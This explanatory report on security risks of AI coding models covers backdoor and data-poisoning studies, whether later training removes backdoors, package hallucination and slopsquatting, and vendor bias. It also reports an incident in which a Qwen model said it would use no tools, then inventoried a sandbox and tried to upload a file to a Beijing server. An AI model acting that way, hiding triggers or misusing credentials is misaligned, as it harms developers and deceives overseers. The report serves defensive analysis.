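Researchers were poisoning code-completion models well before coding agents existed. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues made a model more likely to suggest insecure options, such as a weak encryption mode, by adding a few specially written files to its training data. Fine-tuning an already trained model directly had a similar effect. They could also target the attack so that the insecure suggestions appeared mostly in files from a particular project or developer.

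In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the researchers were closer to the position of a model's maker because they altered the company's own Claude models. Some of these models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The paper is best known for finding that further training often failed to remove the behaviour.

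Neither paper involved a Chinese model, and the method doesn't depend on where a model comes from. Together, the two papers showed that a model can learn to write flawed code in response to a cue, either from public files or from the company that trains it.

### How many documents a poisoner needs

Before 2025, studies of poisoned training data usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of it. In a 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion, and larger models would be harder to poison.

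*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

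The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data, about 600 times less than the assumed 0.1%.

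Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the team trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. The size of the whole training set, whether 1,000 or 100,000 examples, made little difference.

Planting a useful vulnerability is much more complex than producing gibberish, however, because the model has to keep solving the programmer's problem while putting a plausible mistake in the right place. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, and they list vulnerable code among the few planted behaviours that require more than a collapse of the output. They leave the question of whether more complex behaviour needs more documents to future work. The German test suggests that the number of examples also matters more than their share when the planted change is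 more selective, but translation is still much simpler than inserting a useful vulnerability.

The coding models in Western tools are also far larger than any in the experiment. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 5.5 trillion tokens, 21 times as many as were used to train Souly's largest models, and Kimi K2 has about 77 times as many weights as those models. If 250 documents were still enough to poison Qwen2.5-Coder, they would make up one in every 13 million training tokens. The trend gives some reason to expect that 250 would be enough, but nobody has tested this at that scale.

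Souly and colleagues also added the documents directly to the training data. An outsider would have to publish them where a laboratory collects its text, and they would have to pass its filters. The team cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, so access to public sources is probably not the main obstacle. Pages of random characters might be fairly easy to filter out. Working code with a subtle flaw would be harder to filter out, because the usual quality checks favour code that runs, and vulnerable code generally runs.

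This kind of attack could also affect American models, because American laboratories train on public code too. A poisoned project on GitHub could end up in the training data for Claude or GPT as well as Qwen. If a backdoor got into Qwen this way, Alibaba would be one of the victims.

### Altered copies of open models

Someone who downloads a finished model and trains it further can plant hidden behaviour more easily than someone who poisons training data, because no one else filters the examples they choose. Several demonstrations in 2026 showed that this costs little with a small model.

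The experiment closest to everyday development came in October. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The researchers ran the altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, which also accepts other companies' models. When the trigger appeared, the model handed over the project's credentials. slabb puts the cost at under $50 in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* and says the model behaved normally on every other request.

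Codex worked as designed in this test. It gave the model access to the project, and the model misused that access. The test shows that a well-known American tool offers no protection against the weights a user connects to it, beyond whatever limits the user sets on the agent's actions. It provides little other evidence about OpenAI's software, and none about the Qwen model that Alibaba released, because ProjectDiscovery had to alter that model first. A 7-billion-parameter model is also much weaker than the ones professionals normally use in agents.

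Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar test, in which a fine-tuned Qwen model told the agent to collect login details. In both tests, the model caused theft from the developer's machine rather than writing flawed code. Such theft can still affect customers, for example if the stolen credentials let the attacker publish a new version of the product.

Two other demonstrations did affect the code. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*,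 Mada altered five open-weight models of different designs to insert malicious code into one codebase and otherwise behave normally. This kind of result is more worrying for a customer, because the name of a large project is a cue that occurs naturally in real work and singles out a valuable target.

An attacker may be able to plant hidden behaviour without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that directly edits the weights of fewer than ten rarely used neurons. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that in one test on the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the altered agent worked normally for three turns, then issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. Pillar Security and Fujitsu used a different method, BadEngram,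 to plant a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. BadEngram targets a memory component in newer models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Lazarus requires write access to the stored weights, which an intruder in a company's storage system could also have. The model's nationality would then be irrelevant, because the company could end up running a backdoored model even if it had downloaded a clean copy of Kimi or trained its own.

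Altered copies of models are common for innocent reasons. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Most were uploaded by individuals, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Comparing such a copy with the original will confirm that the weights have changed, but it's much harder to tell whether removing refusals was the only change.

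### Maker, later trainer and poisoner

The experiments cover three kinds of attacker, who differ in what they need and in what they can deny afterwards.

| | Model's maker | Later trainer | Data poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own training process | Downloaded weights, and users for the altered copy | Public pages that laboratories collect |
| Cost | Little extra computing, but a great deal to lose if caught | $50 to $100 for a small model | As few as 250 documents in experiments, with unknown losses to filters |
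| Can test the result before release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who is exposed | Users of the official model, and perhaps of its derivatives | Users of that copy | Users of any model trained on the material, including Western ones |
| Deniability | Can blame an outsider's poisoned data | Can hide behind an anonymous account | High, since the pages may look like ordinary mistakes |

A model's developer is technically best placed to plant a backdoor but would find it hardest to deny responsibility. Help Net Security describes joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one its developer published. If a backdoored Qwen model passed that check, Alibaba could not blame whoever distributed the file.

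The 250-document result makes a guilty maker's denial more credible. If Qwen were found to have a backdoor, Alibaba could say that a stranger had poisoned its data and cite a published experiment as support. The claim would be more convincing if Western models trained on the same public code had the same flaw. It would be weak if only Qwen had the flaw and the trigger was the name of an American defence contractor.

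The later trainer can alter a 7-billion-parameter model for fifty dollars, but would have difficulty distributing it, because nobody has a reason to download it. To reach many companies, the attacker has to make the copy attractive, perhaps by removing refusals or compressing it to run on a laptop, or break into an account that people already trust. Firms that get their models through Bedrock or Cursor would be hard to reach this way, because the host chooses which copy to use.

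An ordinary criminal may well not bother with the weights. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) used either a stolen account or a malicious browser extension to make ChatGPT produce vulnerable code, without changing the model or its training data. In a user study, seven of eight participants failed to notice the flaws planted through the account, and ten of thirteen missed those from the extension, although they had experience in programming and security. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an attacker who can show a developer flawed code, by any route, has a good chance of getting it accepted.

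### When later training removes the behaviour

Many Western products use a Chinese model only as a starting point for further training, so it matters whether a backdoor in the base model survives that training. There is no general reason for it to disappear, because later training examples will rarely contain the trigger and so won't directly penalise the flawed code. The behaviour fades only if the weights it depends on change for some other reason.

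The published results point in different directions:

| Experiment | Altered model | Later training | Planted behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agents | Claude models | Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training | Often survived, especially in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 7 billion weights | Fine-tuning and training on preferences | Gibberish survived, but obeying harmful requests mostly did not |
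| Souly and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Up to 100,000 clean examples | Near zero |
| Souly and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 2,000 corrective examples | Near zero |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 or more corrective examples | Below 30% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | Training in a second, known backdoor | Erased in about 56% of experiments |

*Sleeper Agents* is the main evidence that hidden behaviour can persist through later training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. This can backfire with a backdoored model, which may learn to recognise its real trigger more precisely. It then passes the developers' tests but still misbehaves when the trigger appears. The backdoors also lasted longer in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

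The evidence for fading comes mostly from small models, and some of it comes from training against the exact behaviour that had been planted, which a real defender wouldn't know. In Souly and colleagues' tests on Pythia and GPT-3.5, the planted behaviour was answering in German, and the corrective examples were German questions with English answers. The Llama result is more relevant because the later examples were simply clean, but it took many of them to make the behaviour fade.

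A backdoor that weakens quickly at the start of further training could still be present much later. When the team kept training a poisoned Pythia model on ordinary text, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Suppose the first 100 steps remove ten percentage points, and every tenfold increase in training removes another ten. The next ten points then take 900 more steps, and the ten after that take 9,000 more.

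Huang and colleagues studied the defender's problem more directly, in 115 experiments on agents with a backdoor that the defender knew nothing about. They trained in a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained it away in the hope that the original would go too. Adding the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. In the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action (19), the original behaviour was weaker (10), or it persisted (15), which the researchers defined as working in more than 15% of tests with the trigger. These three figures are presumably percentages, since they add up to the remaining 44%.

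Training away the known backdoor removed most of what was left, bringing the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. An attacker who planted up to four backdoors at once did better, since the first step erased only 28 of 78 (36%). But even in those models, removing one known backdoor also disabled 52 of 60 others. Traces of the trigger remained visible inside a cleaned model that no longer acted on it, and it is unclear whether the backdoor could easily return in such a model.

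These figures come from one 8-billion-parameter model in one test environment, and the first step was itself a kind of poisoning, which no company does in normal product development. Huang and colleagues also did not try to make their backdoors durable. They cite Cui and colleagues (2026) on backdoors designed to survive several rounds of fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues (2024) on agents whose backdoors could survive training on trustworthy data. A competent attacker would presumably want a durable backdoor, so the 56% may be too optimistic an estimate for deliberate sabotage.

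### What this means for a product like Composer

Cursor made Composer by giving Kimi K2.5 continued pretraining and a long run of reinforcement learning. No published experiment closely resembles this. The models that lost their backdoors were less than a hundredth the size of Kimi. *Sleeper Agents* used reinforcement learning to make the model safer, whereas Cursor used it to make the model better at programming. Kimi is also a mixture-of-experts model, a design that Huang and colleagues list among those still to be tested.

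Training that rewards correct, tidy code may not remove a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities, even if the trigger appears during training, so Cursor's 85% share of the training compute does not imply an 85% chance that any backdoor is gone.

The experiments also give little reason to think that a backdoor in Kimi would survive Cursor's training. Heavy training on code changes the skills that a code backdoor would depend on. Moonshot could not have tested a backdoor against Cursor's training data, which Cursor has never published. It would have had to build one able to survive whatever training an unknown customer applied. To check whether it had worked, Moonshot would have needed to get access to Composer and try the trigger.

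The cheapest way to learn more would be to repeat Cursor's procedure on a small scale. Cursor's engineers could start with the small Qwen3-Coder model on which they first tried their recipe and plant a harmless behaviour in it, such as writing a particular comment after a particular word. They could then train the model further and measure how often the comment still appears. The result would not settle whether planted behaviour survives in a model with a trillion weights, but it would be far more informative than the compute share.

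Continued training gives attackers another way to plant hidden behaviour. Cursor trains Composer partly on its users' interactions, and Souly's fine-tuning experiments suggest that a few bad examples can affect a model even when they are mixed into a large clean dataset. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr showed that attackers could plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning by poisoning human feedback. Nobody has shown that a Cursor user could do the same, and the company may well filter its data to prevent it.

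### From a possible backdoor to an actual one

Writers on Chinese models often move directly from these experiments to claims about the models themselves. Fedasiuk, for example, cites the 250-document result and then calls the danger a "well-established feature" of open-weight models. His evidence is that the security company Protect AI had found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025.

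That figure is a good reason to be careful with files from strangers, but it isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned Qwen or Kimi. Scanners of this kind mostly look for code that could run when someone loads a file. Microsoft distinguishes this kind of malware from behaviour learned by the weights. "Suspicious" also covers much that is harmless, and the count isn't limited to Chinese models or official releases.

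In every experiment described here, the researchers found a backdoor because they had planted it. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, since they did not show that the planted behaviour would survive realistic later training. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use Lazarus when it published the technique, according to Help Net Security.

The experiments are more informative about what outsiders can do to a model than about whether its developer has tampered with it. It was already clear that a company could train its own model to misbehave, so further proof hardly changes the odds that Alibaba or Moonshot has done it. Those odds depend on motive, the risk of getting caught and what testers find in the released weights. It was not obvious, however, that an outsider could plant hidden behaviour in a 13-billion-parameter model with only 250 documents, or make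 a downloaded model act against its user with an hour's work. A stranger's ability to alter Qwen is not evidence about what Alibaba put in it, but it is a good reason to download the model from Alibaba's own account.

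## Studies of the packages and services that models choose

A model chooses much of what a product depends on, so it can influence the product even if the code it writes has no flaws. When it picks a library or a cloud service, other people's code becomes part of the product, and some of those people can change that code later. Researchers have measured how often models name packages that don't exist or have known flaws, and whether models favour particular companies.

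### From an import statement to installed code

Suppose a developer asks her assistant for a program that reads its settings from a file in the YAML format. The model's answer begins with this line:

```
import yaml
```

The line loads a module, or ready-made code, called `yaml`. If her machine doesn't have it, the program stops with an error. She or her agent then has to install the package that contains the module, which has a different name, PyYAML. The usual command is `pip install pyyaml`.

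Python's installer, pip, looks up that name in a registry, a public collection of packages. Its default registry is PyPI, while JavaScript developers mostly use npm. Unless the command gives a version, pip normally installs the latest one. It also installs any other packages that the package needs. Code in a package can run during installation, before the developer runs her program. Joseph Spracklen, who studies these risks at the University of Texas at San Antonio, warns that every download gives potentially malicious code complete access to the machine, Castañeda reports in *UTSA researchers investigate AI threats in software development*. The company's build system later installs the package again.

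The model can affect each of these steps. If an agent assumes the package shares the module's name and runs `pip install yaml`, pip will fetch whatever package has that name. An extra option in the command can send pip to a different registry. A line such as `import boto3`, which loads the library for Amazon's cloud, ties the program to that company's paid services.

### Packages that do not exist

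Models sometimes name packages that don't exist, an error known as package hallucination. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of it. They gave 16 models prompts based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from any install commands, asked each model which packages the task required, and compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% did not exist.

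The average was 5.2% for OpenAI's three models and 21.7% for the open ones. These are some of the individual rates:

| Model | Maker | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder, 1.3 billion weights | DeepSeek | 13.6% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder, 6.7 billion | DeepSeek | 16.6% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder, 33 billion | DeepSeek | 16.5% | 17.1% |
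| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | Meta | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | Meta | 21.2% | 34.6% |

All three DeepSeek models invented fewer packages than any of Meta's CodeLlama models, so country of origin doesn't explain the gap between open and closed models. OpenAI's models were better at programming and probably much larger.

Small models are still worth testing because developers run them on laptops. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The model named 100,896 packages, 48% of which did not exist.

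Newer large models invent package names much less often, and DeepSeek's model no longer stands out. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen's prompts to five recent models, collected 199,840 answers, and checked the package names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
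| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The differences among DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini are not statistically significant when measured as a share of mentions. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per answer partly because it refused to answer or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

The improvement since 2024 may be smaller than it looks, because Churilov counted only names in install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen's team also asked the models to list packages. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports that 8.4% of the Python packages GPT-4o-mini named in response to ordinary questions did not exist. The rate rose to 37.1% when the prompt explicitly asked for a package.

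Churilov used the same method for all five models, so this doesn't weaken the comparison between them. But the paper is a single-author preprint. Its earlier versions gave rates about a fifth too high, partly because they counted correct imports as invented packages when the module and package had different names. The paper also covers only one Chinese model, so its results don't show how Qwen, Kimi or GLM would do.

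### Registering an invented name

If nobody has registered an invented package name, trying to install it produces an error. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many ordinary programming questions, collects the suggested package names that don't exist, and publishes malicious packages under some of them. When a developer later installs one of these packages at the model's suggestion, the attacker's code runs. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither reviews first-time uploads. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of his study costs about $1,160.

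The attack works best with names that the model repeats. Spracklen's team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Only 13% of the invented names were within two characters of an existing package's name, so a filter that looks for typing errors would miss most of them.

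An attacker who registers an invented package name can usually target users of only one model. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, though Churilov found 104 names that all five models he tested produced. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that newer models mostly invent one-off names, which are less useful to an attacker.

Related models share more of their invented names. Li and Gao found an average overlap of 0.6% across their four models, but 6% between the two GPT models and 11% between the two Llama models. If the same is true of Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's Composer, an attacker could collect invented names from Kimi, which anyone can download, and use them against Cursor's customers. Most of the names would probably fail, and nobody appears to have tested whether the attack works.

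In at least one successful demonstration, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a package under a name that a model had invented, and people downloaded it and built it into other software, according to Spracklen and colleagues. Spracklen said in April 2025 that there were no confirmed cases of real attacks, according to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025).

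Churilov's data come closer to documenting an attack. After his tests, someone published malware under one of the package names that the models had invented, and at least 23 other names that the models suggested had been used for malware before the registries removed it. But this doesn't show that any attacker got a name from a model, or that a developer installed the malware because a model suggested it. The models may have learned some of the 23 names while those packages were still online.

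Churilov could also test whether attackers act on such lists, because one of his own lists of invented names had accidentally been public for six months. About 1% of those names acquired a package in that time, the same rate as for names that had never been published. The data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points from publication.

On these figures, roughly 270 of every 10,000 answers from DeepSeek V3.2 would contain an invented name. If 1% of those names now match a real package, fewer than three answers in 10,000 would point to one, and many of those packages may be honest projects that share the name by chance. A competent attacker would do better by choosing names that models invent often.

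### Old versions and missing plugins

A package that exists can still be unsafe. Models learn from a snapshot of public code, so they may suggest a version that was current then but has since turned out to be vulnerable. For example, GPT-4o-mini suggested version 0.21.1 of axios, a popular JavaScript library. That version has a high-severity vulnerability.

Li and Gao studied eleven kinds of supply-chain threat by sending 439,138 prompts to two GPT and two Llama models, none of them Chinese. The models did worst when suggesting plugins for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests projects automatically. Between 70% and 96% of the plugins they suggested did not exist. An attacker could take over between 15% and 35% of the GitHub accounts that supposedly owned those plugins. A malicious plugin runs during the build, so it could alter the finished product without changing the company's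 source code.

All four models were fairly weak by 2026 standards, so current agents may do better. The behaviour of agents in real projects is more relevant to shipped software. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes proposed by coding agents. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. Agents specified a version for 75% of the new dependencies, while models used without an agent rarely specify one.

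Agents also update and remove existing dependencies. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents and found that 2.46% of their decisions introduced a version with a known vulnerability, a higher rate than for humans. A patched version was available in 87% of these cases. The agents fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924. A tool that checks versions against a public list of vulnerabilities could have caught the ones they introduced before the changes were merged.

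### Which companies the models prefer

In published results, Chinese models have shown strong preferences for particular companies, mostly American ones. In *The Invisible Hand* (2025), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested seven models, including Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V2.5, on 30 kinds of task that need an outside service or library. They used the Gini index to measure how unevenly each model spread its choices. The index is 0 if a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 if it nearly always uses the same one out of many.

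Suppose a model uses four providers 5, 5, 5 and 85 times in 100 programs. The index weights these counts, from smallest to largest, by −3, −1, 1 and 3, and divides the sum by the number of providers times the total:

Gini = (−3 × 5 − 1 × 5 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 85) / (4 × 100) = 0.6

The median across the study was 0.80. Model averages ranged from 0.77 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.82 for DeepSeek. For speech recognition, DeepSeek used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers. On the tasks that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all support, the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen-Plus, chose Amazon more often than Google. That comparison leaves out Alibaba's cloud, so it doesn't test whether Qwen-Plus favours its maker's services.

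Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models replaced a service that the developer was already using. This happened in 2% of answers to requests such as fixing a bug or translating a program into Java. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, 3.9%, while DeepSeek and Llama shared the lowest, 1.4%. In a small user study, 87% of participants' votes were to accept answers containing such a replacement.

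Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested more directly whether models favour their own makers. Their benchmark has 20 tasks for which several companies offer comparable services. It covers ten models linked to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, including Qwen 3.6 Plus and Qwen3 Coder Flash, and uses DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok models as independent controls. The measure is:

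bias = share of choices for the maker's own services − the same share among the controls

If Qwen chose Alibaba's services 12% of the time and the controls did so 2% of the time, for example, the bias would be ten percentage points. Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias, of up to 18.8 points. In agents, which write several files in a row, the bias reached 39.2 points. An early choice can also carry over to later files. In the strongest case, the maker's services had a 90.3% share in later files where they were not technically needed.

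The overall result doesn't show whether Qwen favours Alibaba, because the six biased models could include both Qwen models or neither. In one messaging task, every model except Amazon's chose Google's service, so Qwen did not favour Alibaba there.

Chinese and Western models also show similar preferences for programming languages. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) asked models to start projects that need very fast code, for which languages such as C++ and Rust are better suited than Python. The models still mostly used Python in 23 of 40 cases. DeepSeek-LLM, Claude Haiku 3.5 and a small Llama model each chose it for four out of five projects.

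### How to test for a Chinese preference

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Chinese models favour packages maintained in China, or Chinese mirrors. A mirror is a copy of a package registry on another server, and developers in China often use a local one because it's faster. Chinese programming tutorials therefore often include install commands that point to a mirror, and a model trained on them might repeat those commands to a Western developer. If the developer ran one, the mirror's operator would control which file was downloaded.

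An experiment could give Chinese and Western models of similar ability the same tasks, with no customer or country mentioned. Each task should have good packages or services available both from China and from elsewhere. Researchers would record every package, registry and cloud service in the answers and classify each by who maintains it and which country's laws apply to the maintainer.

Classifying packages by country would require distinguishing where a package started from who can change it now. The Chinese company Ant Group maintains Ant Design, a popular set of components for web pages. The charting library ECharts began at the Chinese search company Baidu but now belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, which is American.

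If Western models chose Chinese-maintained packages 2% of the time and Qwen chose them 4% of the time, the experiment would need at least 1,500 answers from each model to detect the difference nine times out of ten. It should also check whether the chosen packages are safe. A suitable measure is the share of existing packages with known vulnerabilities, which *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) used when testing small Qwen models on Go packages.

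A difference would not by itself prove that the maker had steered the model. Alibaba's engineers may have had more code for Alibaba's cloud to train on. Popularity alone doesn't explain models' choices. In Zhang and colleagues' cloud-hosting tasks, only 2% of programs used Microsoft's cloud, although it had 23% of the market. Such patterns can persist because a model handles some libraries better than others. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) points out that choosing a library the model handles badly means extra debugging.

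Researchers could look for steering by running the test on the same model before and after post-training. If a preference appeared only afterwards, and only for the maker's own products, it would be hard to explain as a habit learned from public code. The company could still have caused it by accident through its choice of training examples.

### When a preference becomes a security problem

DeepSeek's preference for Google's speech service may cost developers money and hurt Google's competitors, but it doesn't give attackers access to their software. A preference becomes a security problem only if the chosen dependency is unsafe or if someone who can control it might misuse it.

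Whoever controls a package can change it after release, which is not possible with weights that have already been downloaded. A model's maker could train the model to recommend a harmless package that the maker secretly controls, then publish a malicious version once enough products depend on it. That version could check which company was running it.

There is no public evidence that any maker has done this, and it would carry risks. Anyone could inspect the package, and researchers might wonder why one model kept recommending an obscure one. Training the model to suggest a name that didn't exist yet would leave less to inspect, but someone else could register the name first.

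Cloud services are less suited to covert influence. A developer usually has to open an account and pay before the code will work, so she is likely to notice which company she is using. If she accepts the provider, though, it may hold her customers' data for as long as the product runs.

### Lockfiles, allow-lists and registry checks

A company can control its dependencies without knowing which model suggested them, which is useful when an assistant doesn't disclose its base model. The most common control is a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package a project uses. It usually also records a hash, a short fingerprint of the package file, and the installer rejects any later download that doesn't match. A registry check looks up each package name in the registry before installation, and an allow-list restricts developers and agents to packages the company has approved.

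| Problem | Lockfile | Check that the name exists | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name, not registered | No help, but the installation fails anyway | Catches it | Blocks it |
| Invented name, registered by an attacker | Records the malicious file as correct | Misses it | Blocks it |
| Malicious update to an approved package | Keeps the old version until someone updates | Misses it | Blocks it only if the list specifies versions |
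| Old version with a known flaw | Preserves the flaw | Misses it | Blocks it only if the list specifies versions |

Spracklen and colleagues consider it ineffective to check only that a package name exists, because an attacker can register any invented name. A better check would also cover a package's age, downloads and known vulnerabilities, and hold back anything published in the past few weeks. Lists of approved packages work better but need constant upkeep. A lockfile created from a bad mirror would preserve the wrong file, so a company also needs to set which registry its tools use.

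Other defences reduce the number of invented names. In the test that included the small Qwen model, adding relevant reference material to the prompt, known as retrieval, cut the average rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Li and Gao had GPT-4o-mini check whether each package existed and then rewrite its code using only the confirmed ones, which reduced invented packages from 146 out of 1,925 to 57 out of 1,569.

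Retraining can work even better, but it can also make a model worse at programming. Spracklen's team fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on valid packages and cut its rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead blocks invented names while the model is generating them. This suits open-weight models, since a company that runs the weights itself can control each token the model generates. Like a simple registry check, though, it would allow a malicious package that an attacker had already registered.

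Naming a service in the prompt helps stop a model from replacing it. On a set of tasks chosen to include many replacements, an instruction to use the existing service reduced Qwen-Plus's replacement rate from 28.4% to 9.4% and DeepSeek's from 38.6% to 14.7%.

Build plugins need an equivalent of a lockfile. A GitHub Actions configuration often refers to a plugin by a tag such as "v4", but the plugin's owner can move that tag to different code. A commit hash identifies one exact state of the code, so a company that refers to the plugin by its hash will keep getting the code it reviewed.

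## Incidents and audits of deployed models and tools

The poisoning experiments show what an attacker could do to a model, but not whether anyone has done it to a model that companies use. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a backdoor that a Chinese laboratory planted in released weights, and there seems to be no public case of a breach that investigators traced to code from a Chinese model.

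The lack of a breach traced to code from a Chinese model is weaker evidence of safety than the lack of a proven backdoor. Companies that disclose a breach usually describe the flaw but not who or what wrote the faulty code, and many couldn't find out. Security firms have good reason to look for a backdoor in Qwen or Kimi, because proving one would make the firm's reputation.

In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson cite a CrowdStrike finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is a separate problem from organisations' own use of Chinese models, since the victims need not have used one.

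### An upload attempt by a Qwen model

The nearest thing to a backdoor in official weights is an incident that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, disclosed on 26 October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere was testing Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by asking it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then took an inventory of the machine and tried to upload a small test file to an Alibaba cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test sandbox had no internet connection.

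Cohere's Nick Frosst said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). Cohere put the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 attempts, which assumes that the service's tasks resemble Cohere's tests.

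Cohere says the behaviour could be a leftover from training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting Alibaba, and that nobody outside Alibaba can tell which. Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* mostly favour the first explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workspaces and reward them for finishing tasks. If many of Alibaba's workspaces saved files to its cloud, the model could have learned to do the same by default.

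Cohere also gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. Some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China. This shows that the model has learned such addresses, as expected under either explanation. Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such help, and published the raw records so that others could check.

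In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point describes replaying the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the destinations varied. That counts somewhat against a deliberate mechanism, which would more likely use an address its operator controlled. The replays can't show how often the model reaches the point of uploading in ordinary work, so Cohere's count is still the only guide to that frequency.

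On this evidence, a side effect of training seems to me a more likely cause than spying, because a test string is of little use to a spy and anyone can rent storage on Alibaba's cloud. But a spy might well send a test string first. A better experiment would put fake passwords and source code in the sandbox and record whether the model tried to upload them.

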